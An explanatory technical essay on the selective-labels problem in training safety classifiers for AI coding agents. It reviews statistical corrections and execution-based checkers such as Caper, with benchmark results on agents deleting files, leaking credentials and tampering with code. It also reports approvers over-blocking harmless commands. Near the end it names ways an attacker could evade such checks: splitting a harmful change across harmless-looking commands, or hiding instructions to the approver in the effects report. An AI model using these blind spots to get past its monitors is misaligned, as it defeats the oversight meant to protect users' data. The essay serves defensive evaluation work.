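When the rules exclude a kind of command completely, finding the right correction no longer solves the problem. For example, a user might ask the agent to shut down the billing system for maintenance, and the agent might propose `kubectl delete namespace billing`. In world A, the company's cluster erases a system's stored data when someone deletes the system, so the command destroys the invoices. In world B, the cluster keeps the data, and an engineer can reattach it after the maintenance. Kubernetes, the software that `kubectl` controls, allows either arrangement.

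Every command the company permitted has the same effect in both worlds. The company ran the same tests, builds and edits and gave them the same labels, so the logs are identical. Any training method therefore produces the same classifier in both worlds, or the same distribution of classifiers if the method involves chance. Blocking the billing command is right in world A and wrong in world B, so the classifier's chances of error in the two worlds add up to 1, as in Taukoor and colleagues' light-curtain example. Lowering one raises the other.

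In the light curtain example, a classifier could perform better if it also received the machine's state. In this case, the classifier lacks an outcome, which the company's rules keep out of the logs.

In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski (1989) describes the general problem as one where the sampling process doesn't identify the quantity of interest, so the data fit more than one answer. Researchers then have to add restrictions from outside the data, and these have to be correct. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that standard corrections don't solve this problem. Reweighting the training data can greatly improve the result in one task and badly damage it in another, even when the two tasks look identical in that data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) applies similar reasoning to rare, severe losses and finds that selectively observed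 outcomes fit a range of possible risks.

### Similar commands and prior knowledge

Real classifiers generalise across commands. One trained on examples of `docker volume rm` destroying data might well give `kubectl delete` a high score too. Machine learning would be impossible without this kind of generalisation, but it relies on the assumption that similar commands have similar effects, which is one of the outside restrictions Manski had in mind. Logs that contain no `kubectl delete` can't be used to check whether the assumption holds for that command.

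The selection rules also affect which similar commands remain. The company's list removed `kubectl delete` but kept `kubectl get` and `kubectl describe`, which only display information. The labelled commands most similar to the billing command are therefore harmless, and a classifier that generalised from them would give the billing command a low score.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) studied 83,311 hotline reports of possible child mistreatment. Call workers chose which reports to investigate, and only those had a recorded outcome, which was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. A model trained on the investigated reports gave fairly low scores to reports that workers would confidently have dismissed. The model's extrapolation therefore agreed with the workers, although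 nobody could check whether either was right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then changed some of the labels to create a stricter selection rule, under which the dismissed cases were negative by construction. This time, what the model learned from the investigated cases did not carry over to the dismissed ones. Testing the model only on cases with observed outcomes did not reveal the failure. A company that tests its classifier on held-out sandbox logs would miss the same kind of failure, because the test records passed through the same filter as the training records. D'Amour (2025) says in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the core problem in evaluating such systems is that the evaluation data come from the decision system the new one is meant to improve.

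A better reply is that a language model's general training lets it rule out any world in which `kubectl delete` only displays information. The two-worlds argument limits only what a classifier can learn from the logs, and the classifier may have learned more from its earlier training. That prior knowledge could well lead it to block the billing command, which would be a sensible decision without further information.

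However, the classifier can't tell from general knowledge of Kubernetes how this company's cluster handles stored data, since both arrangements are common enough for manuals to describe them. It would also need the cluster's settings. The company can't use the logs to measure how often prior knowledge leads to the right verdict on excluded commands. Training on the logs could also weaken that knowledge, because a model can fit data in which only 0.21% of examples are harmful very well by giving nearly everything a low score.

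### Three ways to code a blocked command

In the example with 10,000 proposals, the sandbox blocked 180 harmful and 196 harmless commands. The company can drop these 376 commands from the training data, label them all safe, or label them all harmful.

| Treatment of blocked commands | Commands labelled harmful | Training examples | Share labelled harmful | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 20 | 9,624 | 0.21% | 0 |
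| Label them safe | 20 | 10,000 | 0.20% | 180 |
| Label them harmful | 396 | 10,000 | 3.96% | 196 |

Dropping blocked commands and labelling them safe have very different effects on a command that the sandbox always blocks, even though the overall shares make the two seem almost equivalent. If the company drops the command, the classifier has no examples of it and has to extrapolate, perhaps with help from prior knowledge. If the company labels it safe, the classifier gets many examples of a dangerous command with the wrong label, and more training makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

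Labelling blocked commands harmful at least errs towards caution, but it changes what the classifier learns to predict. Its target becomes

$$P(S=0 \mid x) + P(S=1 \mid x)\,P(H \mid x, S=1)$$

where $S=0$ now means that the sandbox blocked the command. For a command that the sandbox always blocks, this equals 1 whether or not the command would have done any harm. In the example, 376 of the 396 harmful labels, or 95%, come from the blocking rule and only 20 from observed damage. The classifier would mostly learn to imitate the blocklist. It would also do well on a test set labelled in the same way, because the test would reward agreement with the list.

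A classifier that imitates the list might recognise a reworded version of a command that the list catches only in its usual form. But if the list blocks all network access, the classifier will also learn to block ordinary downloads. For commands the list already catches, the company could keep using the list, which is cheaper and more predictable.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue for using the decision-maker's verdict as the label under certain conditions. They estimate the probability that a case will pass the human decision, and when it is below a small threshold (5% in their experiments), they use the human verdict in place of the missing outcome. They assume that knowledgeable people are probably right when they consistently reject a kind of case. The resulting model predicts a "hybrid target" that is partly an outcome and partly a human judgement.

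A blocklist is a fixed rule that blocks the same commands every time, so its consistency is not evidence that those commands are harmful. If an engineer listed `kubectl delete` after seeing it cause several outages, labelling it harmful adds that useful experience to the training data. But if the engineer copied the list from the internet, the classifier will learn somebody else's caution as if it were observed harm.

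*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that come into being only if a case is accepted. A missing diagnosis is the first kind, because an untested patient either has a blocked artery or doesn't. The label for a command that never ran is the second kind. The command harmed nobody, so its label has to mean the harm it would have done in the system's state at the time, and reviewers need to know this before they try to fill it in.

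If the company has no good basis for a label, it can leave the label empty but keep the rest of the record. Chen and colleagues record such labels as "NaN", the usual code for a missing number, and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) uses a star. The company can then count the unlabeled commands and see which kinds have no outcomes, and it still has the inputs needed for later corrections.

### Feedback only from allowed commands

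Retraining on data from deployment may not fill the gaps, because the classifier now determines which commands run. The company can observe outcomes only for the commands the classifier allows.

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) named this kind of learning after a person who inspects apples one at a time. The person can only learn whether an apple is good by tasting it, so they never find out whether the apples they rejected were good. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) gives spam filtering as a practical example.

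Suppose, for example, that the company blocks any kind of command that has done harm in at least 5% of its recorded runs. Database migrations do harm 2% of the time, so the company should allow them. In round one, the agent runs ten migrations. The chance that at least one goes wrong is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. If one does, the recorded harm rate is 10%, and the retrained classifier blocks every migration the agent proposes in round two and later. Since no new migrations run, the recorded rate stays at 10%.

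Unlike excessive strictness, which the company never discovers, excessive leniency tends to correct itself, but only after causing damage. Suppose another kind of command does harm 20% of the time, but its first ten runs happen to go well, which has a probability of about 11%. The classifier keeps allowing the command. There is then an 89% chance that at least one of the next ten runs does harm, which would raise the recorded rate to 5% or more and lead to a block.

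The company could retrain on the latest round alone, but once the classifier blocks migrations, that round contains none, so the migration that went wrong is missing too. The retrained classifier has to extrapolate from other commands and may start allowing migrations again. That would be fine here, since migrations are safe enough, but retraining could undo a justified block in the same way.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can end as far as possible from the right answer. In their constructed example, every applicant would repay a loan. Nine-tenths of them belong to a majority group, and the lender's model has one adjustable number, which raises the minority's scores and lowers the majority's. If the lender could see every applicant's outcome, retraining would set the number to zero,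 and the lender would accept everyone. If the number starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the minority, sees all of them repay, and retrains to the highest value allowed. The lender then keeps rejecting the majority, although the applicants never changed.

A user can interrupt this pattern by overriding a block or running the command by hand, which lets the company record the outcome. But users probably override blocks when they already believe a command is safe, so these outcomes are also a selected sample, much like the deletions that the engineer let through.

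The standard remedy is to accept some cases that the model would reject. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes an algorithm by Helmbold and colleagues that does this at random. After $m$ mistakes and $t$ accepted cases, it accepts a case it would otherwise reject with probability $\sqrt{(m+1)/t}$. With three mistakes and 400 accepted cases, that probability is one in ten. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives a method that doesn't rely on random choice. If the set of candidate rules is learnable and one of them fits the data perfectly, the share of the method's decisions that are mistakes approaches zero over time. But this guarantee counts all mistakes equally, even one that deletes a database.

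Whether experiments are worthwhile depends partly on how much future gains matter. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, analyses a decision-maker, such as a lender, who doesn't know how often applicants succeed. If later gains count for less than immediate ones, the best policy can be to stop accepting applicants at some point, after which the lender's estimate of the success rate never changes. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always gives each applicant some chance of acceptance.

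For database migrations, the company could follow the second policy by occasionally allowing one after making a backup. If the verdict was wrong, repairs would take an hour and the company would gain a label that the logs lacked. In world A, applying the same policy to `kubectl delete namespace billing` would occasionally destroy the invoices to test whether the command was still dangerous.

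## Statistical corrections for missing outcomes

Before running anything dangerous, the company can try to correct for gaps in its existing logs. There are several statistical methods for this, but each adds an assumption that the company cannot confirm from the logs alone. Most also need at least a few labelled examples of the kind of command in question.

### Weighting the labelled records

Importance weighting lets each labelled action stand in for similar actions that have no label. An action with input $x$ gets the weight

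$$w(x) = \frac{1}{P(S=1 \mid x)}$$

where the denominator is the chance that such an action ran and got a label.

Suppose the agent proposes 5,000 file edits and 5,000 test runs, and the company keeps every edit but only a random tenth of the test runs. The classifier is wrong about 0.5% of edits and 2% of test runs. The logs then contain 35 errors in 5,500 records (25 on edits and 10 on test runs), an error rate of about 0.6%. Counting each logged test run ten times gives 125 errors in 10,000, or 1.25%, which is the true rate.

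Weighting works only if harmful and harmless actions with the same input are equally likely to be labeled. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that a model such as logistic regression then needs no correction during training. The weights are mainly useful for training overly simple models and for estimating overall error rates, as above.

Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every input has a non-zero chance of a label. As that chance falls, the weight grows:

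| Kind of command | Chance of a label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| File edits | 100% | 1 |
| Test runs | 10% | 10 |
| `kubectl delete`, if the company ran a random 1% | 1% | 100 |
| `kubectl delete`, under the company's list | 0 | undefined |

Large weights make an estimate unstable. If the agent proposes `kubectl delete` 2,000 times and 200 of those are harmful, running a random 1% will include two harmful ones on average. Each counts as 100, so the average estimate is 200, the correct number. But there is a 13% chance that the sample includes no harmful deletions, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 14% chance that it includes at least four, which gives an estimate of 400 or more.

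If the data contain no labelled deletions, weighting can't correct for their absence. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that it is rarely reasonable to assume overlap when human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so weighting the data on released defendants can't show what ineligible defendants would have done if released.

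Unlike a lender or a court, the company wrote the rules and can calculate each command's exact chance of getting a label. Under a fixed list of permitted commands, that chance is always either 0 or 1. Every surviving record therefore gets a weight of 1, so weighting changes nothing. A statistical model might instead estimate the chance for `kubectl delete` at 0.1%, which implies a weight of 1,000, but there is still no record to apply that weight to.

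Weighting by the command's text also fails for the engineer who approved 690 of 700 harmless `rm -rf data` commands and 15 of 300 harmful ones. The engineer approved 70.5% of the commands, so every approved deletion gets the same weight, about 1.4, and the harm rate in the logs stays at 2.1%. If the logs recorded whether each folder held the only copy of something important, the 15 harmful deletions would each get a weight of 20 and the 690 harmless ones a weight just above 1. The weighted totals would then match the true counts of 300 harmful and 700 harmless commands.

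### Comparing sandboxes with different rules

Courts often assign bail cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. A lenient judge might have released a defendant whom a strict judge detained, so the lenient judge's cases include outcomes that are missing from the strict judge's. Chen and colleagues treat the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects whether an outcome is recorded but has no other connection with the outcome.

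The company could do the same with several sandboxes that have different permission rules. It would have to assign commands at random, because if the stricter sandbox got the riskier tasks, the company couldn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the tasks. It should also assign individual commands from the same saved state, not whole sessions. Agents change their plans when a command is blocked, so two sandboxes that started with the same session would soon receive different commands.

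A permitted command must also have the same outcome in every sandbox. This condition holds automatically when judges decide whom to release, because a released defendant's record shows what the defendant did, whichever judge granted the release. It may not hold for sandboxes, because removing network access changes what a command does as well as which commands run. The sandboxes should therefore have identical contents and differ only in their permission rules.

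For example, suppose the company sends 1,000 `rm -rf data` commands to each of two disposable environments, and 300 in each group are harmful. In one, the engineer decides alone. In the other, software also permits a random fifth of the deletions that the engineer blocks. With average luck, the results would be:

| | Engineer alone | Engineer plus random permission |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless deletions that ran | 690 | 692 |
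| Harmful deletions that ran | 15 | 72 |
| Blocked deletions | 295 | 236 |

Randomly permitting some blocked deletions added 59 to the data, of which 57 (97%) were harmful. Because these 59 are a random sample of the deletions the engineer blocked, the company can apply the same rate to all 295 blocked deletions in the first environment, which gives 285 harmful ones. Adding the 15 harmful deletions that the engineer approved gives 300 in 1,000, which is the true number.

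Adding a second, more lenient engineer would be less useful than permitting some deletions at random. This engineer would permit only the extra deletions they found acceptable, and the harm rate among those might not apply to the deletions that remained blocked.

Chen and colleagues give a formula that goes straight to the overall harm rate. Write $D=1$ if the command ran, $Y=1$ if it did harm and $Z$ for the sandbox. Then

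$$P(H \mid x) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(DY, Z \mid x)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D, Z \mid x)}$$

With two sandboxes, the formula divides the number of extra harmful runs by the number of extra runs. In the example it gives 57/59, or 97%, more than three times the true rate of 30%. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right only under a further assumption. Roughly, hidden information that predicts harm must not also predict the difference in the sandboxes' chances of permitting the command. In the example it does, because the engineer had already approved nearly all the harmless deletions, so mostly harmful ones remained for the software to permit. The formula would work if the second sandbox raised the chance of permission by the same number of percentage points for harmful and harmless deletions. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings.

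Neither calculation provides information about the outcome of a command that every sandbox blocks. Using several sandboxes can enlarge the support, but only to include commands that at least one of them permits.

### Labels from experts who agree

If nobody will run a command, the company could ask people what the command would have done. A method that De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed in 2018 uses the human verdict as the label for kinds of cases that people almost always reject. But most organisations have only one person assess each case, so what looks like agreement may be one person's habit. For example, if one cautious engineer reviewed every deployment command, the records would be consistent but would reflect only that engineer's judgment.

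In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) check whether apparent agreement among experts comes from only a few of them. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's cases counted slightly more in training. If only a few experts account for a confident prediction, the method doesn't count it as agreement and keeps the observed outcome as the label.

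They tested the method on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts, who chose which patients to prioritise. The recorded outcome was hospitalisation, but in the simulation older patients and those in severe pain also needed priority. A model trained on hospitalisation alone had an AUROC of 0.796 for identifying the patients who needed priority. Using the experts' decisions as labels where they agreed raised the AUROC to about 0.86, even when the experts did badly on the remaining patients.

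The method fails when all the experts make the same mistake. When every simulated expert turned away every woman, the AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.602. When only half did, it was 0.816, still slightly better than with outcomes alone. Decision records can reveal a bias that only some experts have, but not whether a belief they all share is true.

This supports the company less than it seems to, for two reasons. In these simulations, every patient had a recorded hospitalisation outcome, so the gains came more from improving an incomplete label than from filling in a missing one. In the 2018 study, which used real child-welfare data, adding the human verdicts made almost no difference to overall performance, probably because call workers rejected few reports predictably enough to qualify. But in the later study, which used 46,544 calls to the same hotline, the model was better at finding cases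 in which investigators confirmed the report or offered the family services, and it still predicted removals from home well. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues could check this only for calls that led to an investigation.

The company could show `kubectl delete namespace billing` to several engineers, together with the cluster's settings. If they all agreed that it would destroy the invoices, the company would have a reasonable label without running the command. Without the settings, they might all assume that the cluster erases stored data, and their wrong label would cause a false block on a cluster that keeps it. If they all wrongly assumed that `make clean` is harmless, their label would cause misses.

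### Testing observed and estimated outcomes separately

A test score that pools expert estimates with observed outcomes can hide a serious failure. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a study of 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Doctors could observe whether 1,068 of them regained consciousness. Nobody can know whether the other 1,429 would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew life support or because organ failure or another arrest intervened. Three to five experts reviewed each of these 1,429 cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery.

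Shen and colleagues scored their models on the observed outcomes using AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. For patients with unknown outcomes, they measured the average gap between the model's probability and the experts' average estimate.

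| Neural model | AUROC, observed outcomes | Brier score, observed outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on observed outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate pull towards expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong pull towards expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

These models have nearly the same AUROC. The predictions of the model trained on observed outcomes differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average. The model pulled most strongly toward those estimates nearly matched them, but its probabilities for patients with known outcomes were much worse than predicting 50% for everyone. The two models that used expert estimates also gave extra weight to observed poor outcomes during training, so the expert estimates alone don't explain how they differ from the first model.

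The conflict probably arises because the two groups differ in ways not captured by the few early clinical measurements the models used. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, while most expert estimates of the others' chance of recovery were 1% or less. Patients with similar measurements get similar predictions whichever group they are in, so lowering the prediction for a patient in one group also lowers it for similar patients in the other.

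Shen and colleagues stress that agreement with the experts doesn't prove that the predictions are correct. All the patients also came from one hospital, and that hospital's treatment decisions determined which outcomes were missing.

The company can use the separate evaluation without the model. In the example with 10,000 proposals, 9,624 commands have observed outcomes, and engineers could estimate the outcomes of the 376 that the sandbox blocked. A classifier that is right about 99% of the observed outcomes but agrees with the engineers on only half of the blocked commands, no better than a coin flip, would still score 97% on all 10,000 commands combined.

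### Ranges instead of single figures

Partial identification calculates the result under every set of missing outcomes that the data allow and reports the lowest and highest values, without guessing which set is correct.

Suppose the classifier would allow 4 of the 20 commands known to be harmful, which is a miss rate of 20% among observed outcomes. Of the 376 blocked commands, it would allow 100 and block 276, but nobody knows which of them are harmful. Write $m$ for the number of harmful commands among the 100 and $c$ for the number among the 276. The miss rate over all the proposals is

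$$\frac{4+m}{20+m+c}$$

It ranges from 4/296 (1.4%) if the classifier is right about every blocked command ($m=0$, $c=276$) to 104/120 (87%) if the classifier is wrong about all of them ($m=100$, $c=0$).

The same missing outcomes have much less effect on the false-block rate. If the classifier would block 96 of the 9,604 commands known to be harmless, its false-block rate is between 1.0% and 3.8%. The 376 unknown commands are few compared with the known harmless ones, but they outnumber the known harmful ones, which are used to calculate the miss rate, by almost 19 to 1.

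More information narrows the range. For example, engineers might establish that at least 80 of the 100 commands were harmless downloads and that at least 120 of the 276 would have destroyed data. The highest possible miss rate is then 24/160, or 15%, so the 20% calculated from observed outcomes alone was too high. This conclusion depends on the engineers being right about those commands. The ranges also don't account for sampling error, which is large with only 20 known harmful commands, or for any commands that the company never logged.

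Combining data from several sandboxes can also narrow a range. With the engineer alone, between 15 and 310 of the 1,000 `rm -rf data` commands are harmful, or 1.5% to 31%. With random permission as well, between 72 and 308 are harmful, or 7.2% to 30.8%. Both ranges describe the same kind of command, so Chen and colleagues' method takes the higher lower limit and the lower upper limit, giving 7.2% to 30.8%. If the company blocks any kind of command with a harm rate of at least 5%, it could not decide from the engineer's data alone, but it can use the combined range to block these deletions without knowing the exact rate.

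A range can also be enough to choose between two classifiers. If they give the same verdict on every blocked command, the missing outcomes add the same number of errors to both, so the one with fewer errors on observed outcomes has fewer errors overall. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove a more general result for algorithms that must balance accuracy against fairness between two groups. In some cases, the observed data are enough to construct a replacement algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

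The harm rate for `kubectl delete` alone could be anything from 0 to 100% with no labelled examples and no outside information, which restates the two-worlds argument as a range.

### What lenders have gained from reject inference

Lenders have tried for decades to fill in missing outcomes, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. They call this reject inference. Most studies test it only on accepted applicants, which has the same flaw as testing a safety classifier only on permitted commands. Kozodoi and colleagues could test it better because Monedo, a lender offering small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved in the usual way.

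They trained models on 39,579 accepted applications, with various uses of another 18,047 rejected ones, and tested them on the random sample:

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Label them all bad | 0.668 |
| Ignore them | 0.798 |
| Heckman's correction, in its best version | 0.803 |
| Importance weighting | 0.804 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 |

In lending, labelling every rejected applicant as bad did far worse than ignoring rejected applicants. This is equivalent to labelling every blocked command as harmful. Importance weighting and Heckman's correction made almost no difference.

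Kozodoi and colleagues' method, bias-aware self-learning, did best in the test. It first drops the rejected applicants who are most and least similar to accepted ones. A simple model then labels the remaining applicants whose outcomes it predicts most confidently, and a stronger model trains on the result. Most of the improvement came from the filtering step. Applied to agent commands, a filter like this would probably discard `kubectl delete namespace billing` because it is unlike anything in the logs, even though commands like this are the ones for which the company most needs an answer.

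Correcting the evaluation helped more than correcting the training. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUROC from accepted applicants, the typical error was 0.123. They reduced it to 0.011 by drawing random outcomes for the rejected applicants from an existing scoring model's default probabilities and averaging over many draws. Weighting the accepted applicants gave an error of 0.128, no better than no correction. The company has no model with believable probabilities for the commands it always blocks, so it would have to use engineers' estimates.

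Monedo automated its approvals, which limits the influence of hidden information. Chen and colleagues later tested the opposite situation with 10,459 home-loan applications with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers who used information missing from the dataset, and hid the outcomes of the applications these officers rejected. Importance weighting again did about as well as no correction. Methods that used the differences between officers did better, particularly when the hidden information had more influence. Training against the worst case in the range even beat the exact formula in simulations that satisfied the formula's extra assumption, perhaps because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate.

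### Reach of each correction

| Correction | Main assumption | Inside the support | Outside the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | the recorded input explains which actions got labels | corrects overall rates, but is unstable when labels are rare | undefined |
| Several sandboxes | random assignment, and the same outcome in each sandbox | can estimate harm among commands that only some sandboxes permit | no help with commands that all of them block |
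| Expert-consistency labels | experts who agree are right | can improve an incomplete outcome label | supplies a label that the logs can't check |
| Separate evaluation | expert estimates are informative | measures accuracy against observed outcomes | measures only agreement with experts |
| Partial identification | the log includes the blocked commands | gives a range, narrow when few outcomes are missing | gives 0 to 100% unless outside information narrows it |
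| Reject inference by self-learning | rejected cases near the accepted ones follow similar patterns | small gains in lending | extrapolates, and the best-performing version drops the most distant cases |

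## Getting evidence about actions too dangerous to run

No statistical correction can produce an outcome for a command that every sandbox blocks. To learn about `kubectl delete namespace billing`, the company needs to get new evidence without losing the invoices. Several substitutes for a real run each recover some of the evidence that the sandbox and the dataset rules excluded, but each also adds its own error.

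| Substitute | Evidence it restores | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable copy with rollback | outcomes of commands that do local damage | the copy can differ from the real system, and nothing can undo effects outside it |
| Simulated network service | what a command asks of another system, and what it does after the reply | the reply reflects the builder's assumptions |
| Language model that predicts effects | an expected effect for any command, including remote and delayed ones | the expected effect may not be the real one |
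| Label based on the attempt | a label for a command that failed or that the sandbox blocked | somebody has to judge what the command would have done |
| Synthetic commands labelled by a stronger model | inputs that agents never got as far as proposing | artificial examples, and the labelling model's mistakes |

### Running a command and undoing it

Caper, the system built by Wu and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence about disposable copies. Caper takes a snapshot, runs the proposed command under tracing, and withholds the output so the agent can't react to it yet. A language model acting as the approver then reads the user's request, the conversation, the command, and a report of its effects. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and releases the output, so the command runs only once. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot.

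Most of a raw trace is routine activity, such as loading system libraries. Caper records what the shell and the tracing tool do on their own when the container starts, and subtracts this from each trace. Its report lists lasting file changes, connection attempts and printed output, along with the process responsible and the files that process had read beforehand. It also includes any read of a password or key file, even if nothing visible follows. For small text files, the report shows which lines changed. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the trace. The snapshot and tracing add about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one.

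### Dangerous tasks and their safe twins

A checker can avoid all harm by blocking everything, so each of Wu and colleagues' 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin that differs only in the code of the tool the agent runs. The tasks come from 13 small projects in which the user asks the agent to run the tool, for example to deploy the project. Both versions of the tool do the requested job, but the dangerous one also deletes or overwrites a file the user didn't mention. A program checked the files after each run, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgment of what happened.

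With no check, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Checks that read only text made little difference. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of dangerous tasks and the matching harmless command in 3.9% of twins, and Liu and colleagues' rule-based check blocked 2.0% of each. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 1.0% of twins. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, keeping the same agent and approving model, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

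They also kept Caper's approver and changed only the evidence it received:

| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

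A language model read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep, and predicted what would happen. With these predictions, 4 harmful outcomes remained, compared with 8 under Caper, but the difference is too small to show that predictions prevent more harm. The approver also wrongly blocked 63 twins when given predictions, compared with 1 under Caper. The predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every twin that contained one. But it also blocked 46% of the twins that used a plain script, whose code the predicting model could read in full. According to Wu and colleagues, a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, so it blocks to be safe.

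Errors like these would do a lot of damage if the approver's verdicts were used as training labels. In the earlier example, the company's sandbox blocked 196 harmless commands. At the error rates measured on the twins, verdicts based on predicted effects would mislabel about 121 of them as harmful, compared with about 2 for verdicts based on observed effects. The rates for ordinary commands may well be lower, because each twin has exactly the same text as a dangerous task.

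An approver still needs good judgement when it can see an action's effects. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker approver, observed effects cut its false blocks from 53.9% of twins to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Removing the changed lines from the report also raised harmful outcomes among the overwriting tasks from 3 to 10, while those among the deletion tasks barely changed. Without those lines, an overwritten file shows up only as a change in size, whereas a deleted file is still obvious.

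The test covers a narrow kind of harm. All 102 tasks involve destroying a local file, which comparing the files before and after will nearly always reveal. The tasks come from only 13 projects, so they amount to far fewer than 102 independent tests. They also require little judgement about what the user wanted. An approver that saw the command and its observed effects, but not the request, did better than Caper, with harm in 1.0% of dangerous tasks and no false blocks.

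The 682 tasks from SABER, the benchmark of damage done during project work, are more varied. Harm occurred in 19.7% of them without a check, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. But the improvement was uneven:

| Kind of harm in SABER | No check | Auto mode | Caper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tampering | 16.7% | 17.5% | 2.6% |
| Information leak | 27.2% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| File-system destruction | 14.9% | 14.9% | 10.6% |
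| Data destruction | 27.3% | 13.0% | 14.3% |

Caper helped most with leaks and tampering. For data destruction it did no better than auto mode, though they differed by about one task. The comparison omits tasks where one of the systems had no final verdict. Judging from the percentages, about 47 of the 84 file-system tasks (56%) remained, compared with 89% of the others. So even in this evaluation, the evidence is weakest for data destruction, which can be hard to reverse.

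### Effects that leave the container

Wu and colleagues list network requests, writes to remote services and processes started by the command as effects that Caper can't undo, so Caper runs without a network. For the billing command, the report would therefore show only a failed attempt to reach the cluster. The approver would still have to predict the most important effect, which is whether the invoices would survive.

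YoloFS lets an agent inspect and revert its own file changes after each command. On SABER, which treats network effects as real, 21.2% of tasks run with YoloFS ended in harm, slightly more than with no check. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that the agent couldn't recall after sending them. Leaving the decision to revert to the agent was also a problem for local files. Of the 36 dangerous tasks in which the agent never reverted anything, 33 ended in harm.

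A simulated service recovers some of the missing evidence. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the container's traffic to a recording proxy, a program that logs each request and answers with a placeholder. The log then contains the full request, not just an attempt to connect. The reply also lets the command continue, so a script that deletes a backup only after uploading it would proceed to the deletion, and the proxy could record both steps.

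However, whoever builds the simulation decides the reply. A placeholder that reports the billing system as deleted produces the same record whether the cluster erases the stored invoices (world A) or keeps them (world B). A test cluster with invented invoices could show which happens if an engineer copied the production cluster's storage settings correctly. If the engineer kept the default settings, the record might show surviving invoices when the production cluster would have erased them. This error is hard to notice because the label comes from a real run. Caper labels simulated replies in its report, and a training record should do the same.

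Even a faithful copy provides evidence about only one run of one command. An attacker who knows how Caper works could spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless, or hide instructions to the approver in text that ends up in the report. Neither of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks includes such an attacker.

### Asking a model what would happen

A language model can describe the effects of a command that is too dangerous to run anywhere. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ToolEmu, an early system that uses a language model in place of the tools. When the agent makes a tool call, the model writes what the call might have returned, so researchers can look for risky behaviour without running anything. The same approach could simulate remote and delayed effects, and continue a session after a command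 that would have wrecked a real workspace.

But an emulated result is the model's prediction of what the call will do, as Wu and colleagues point out, and the code the call runs may do something else. Emulating the billing command requires assuming either world A or world B. Unless the model has the cluster's settings, its output is not evidence about which is true.

In principle, the company could replace such predictions with observed effects wherever a copy is available. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that makes agents safer. The agents did digital office work, such as publishing reports and filing compliance documents, under rules about which tools and data they could use. In one setting, a language model predicted the consequences of each action it had to check, and the software blocked actions with a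 high predicted risk until the agent revised them. In another, the software ran the action in a separate copy and checked the result against the rules. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100. The safety score falls when an agent breaks the rules, and the completion score measures how much of the task it finished.

| Agent's model | No prediction: safety / completion | Predicted effects: safety / completion | Executed in a copy: safety / completion |
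|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
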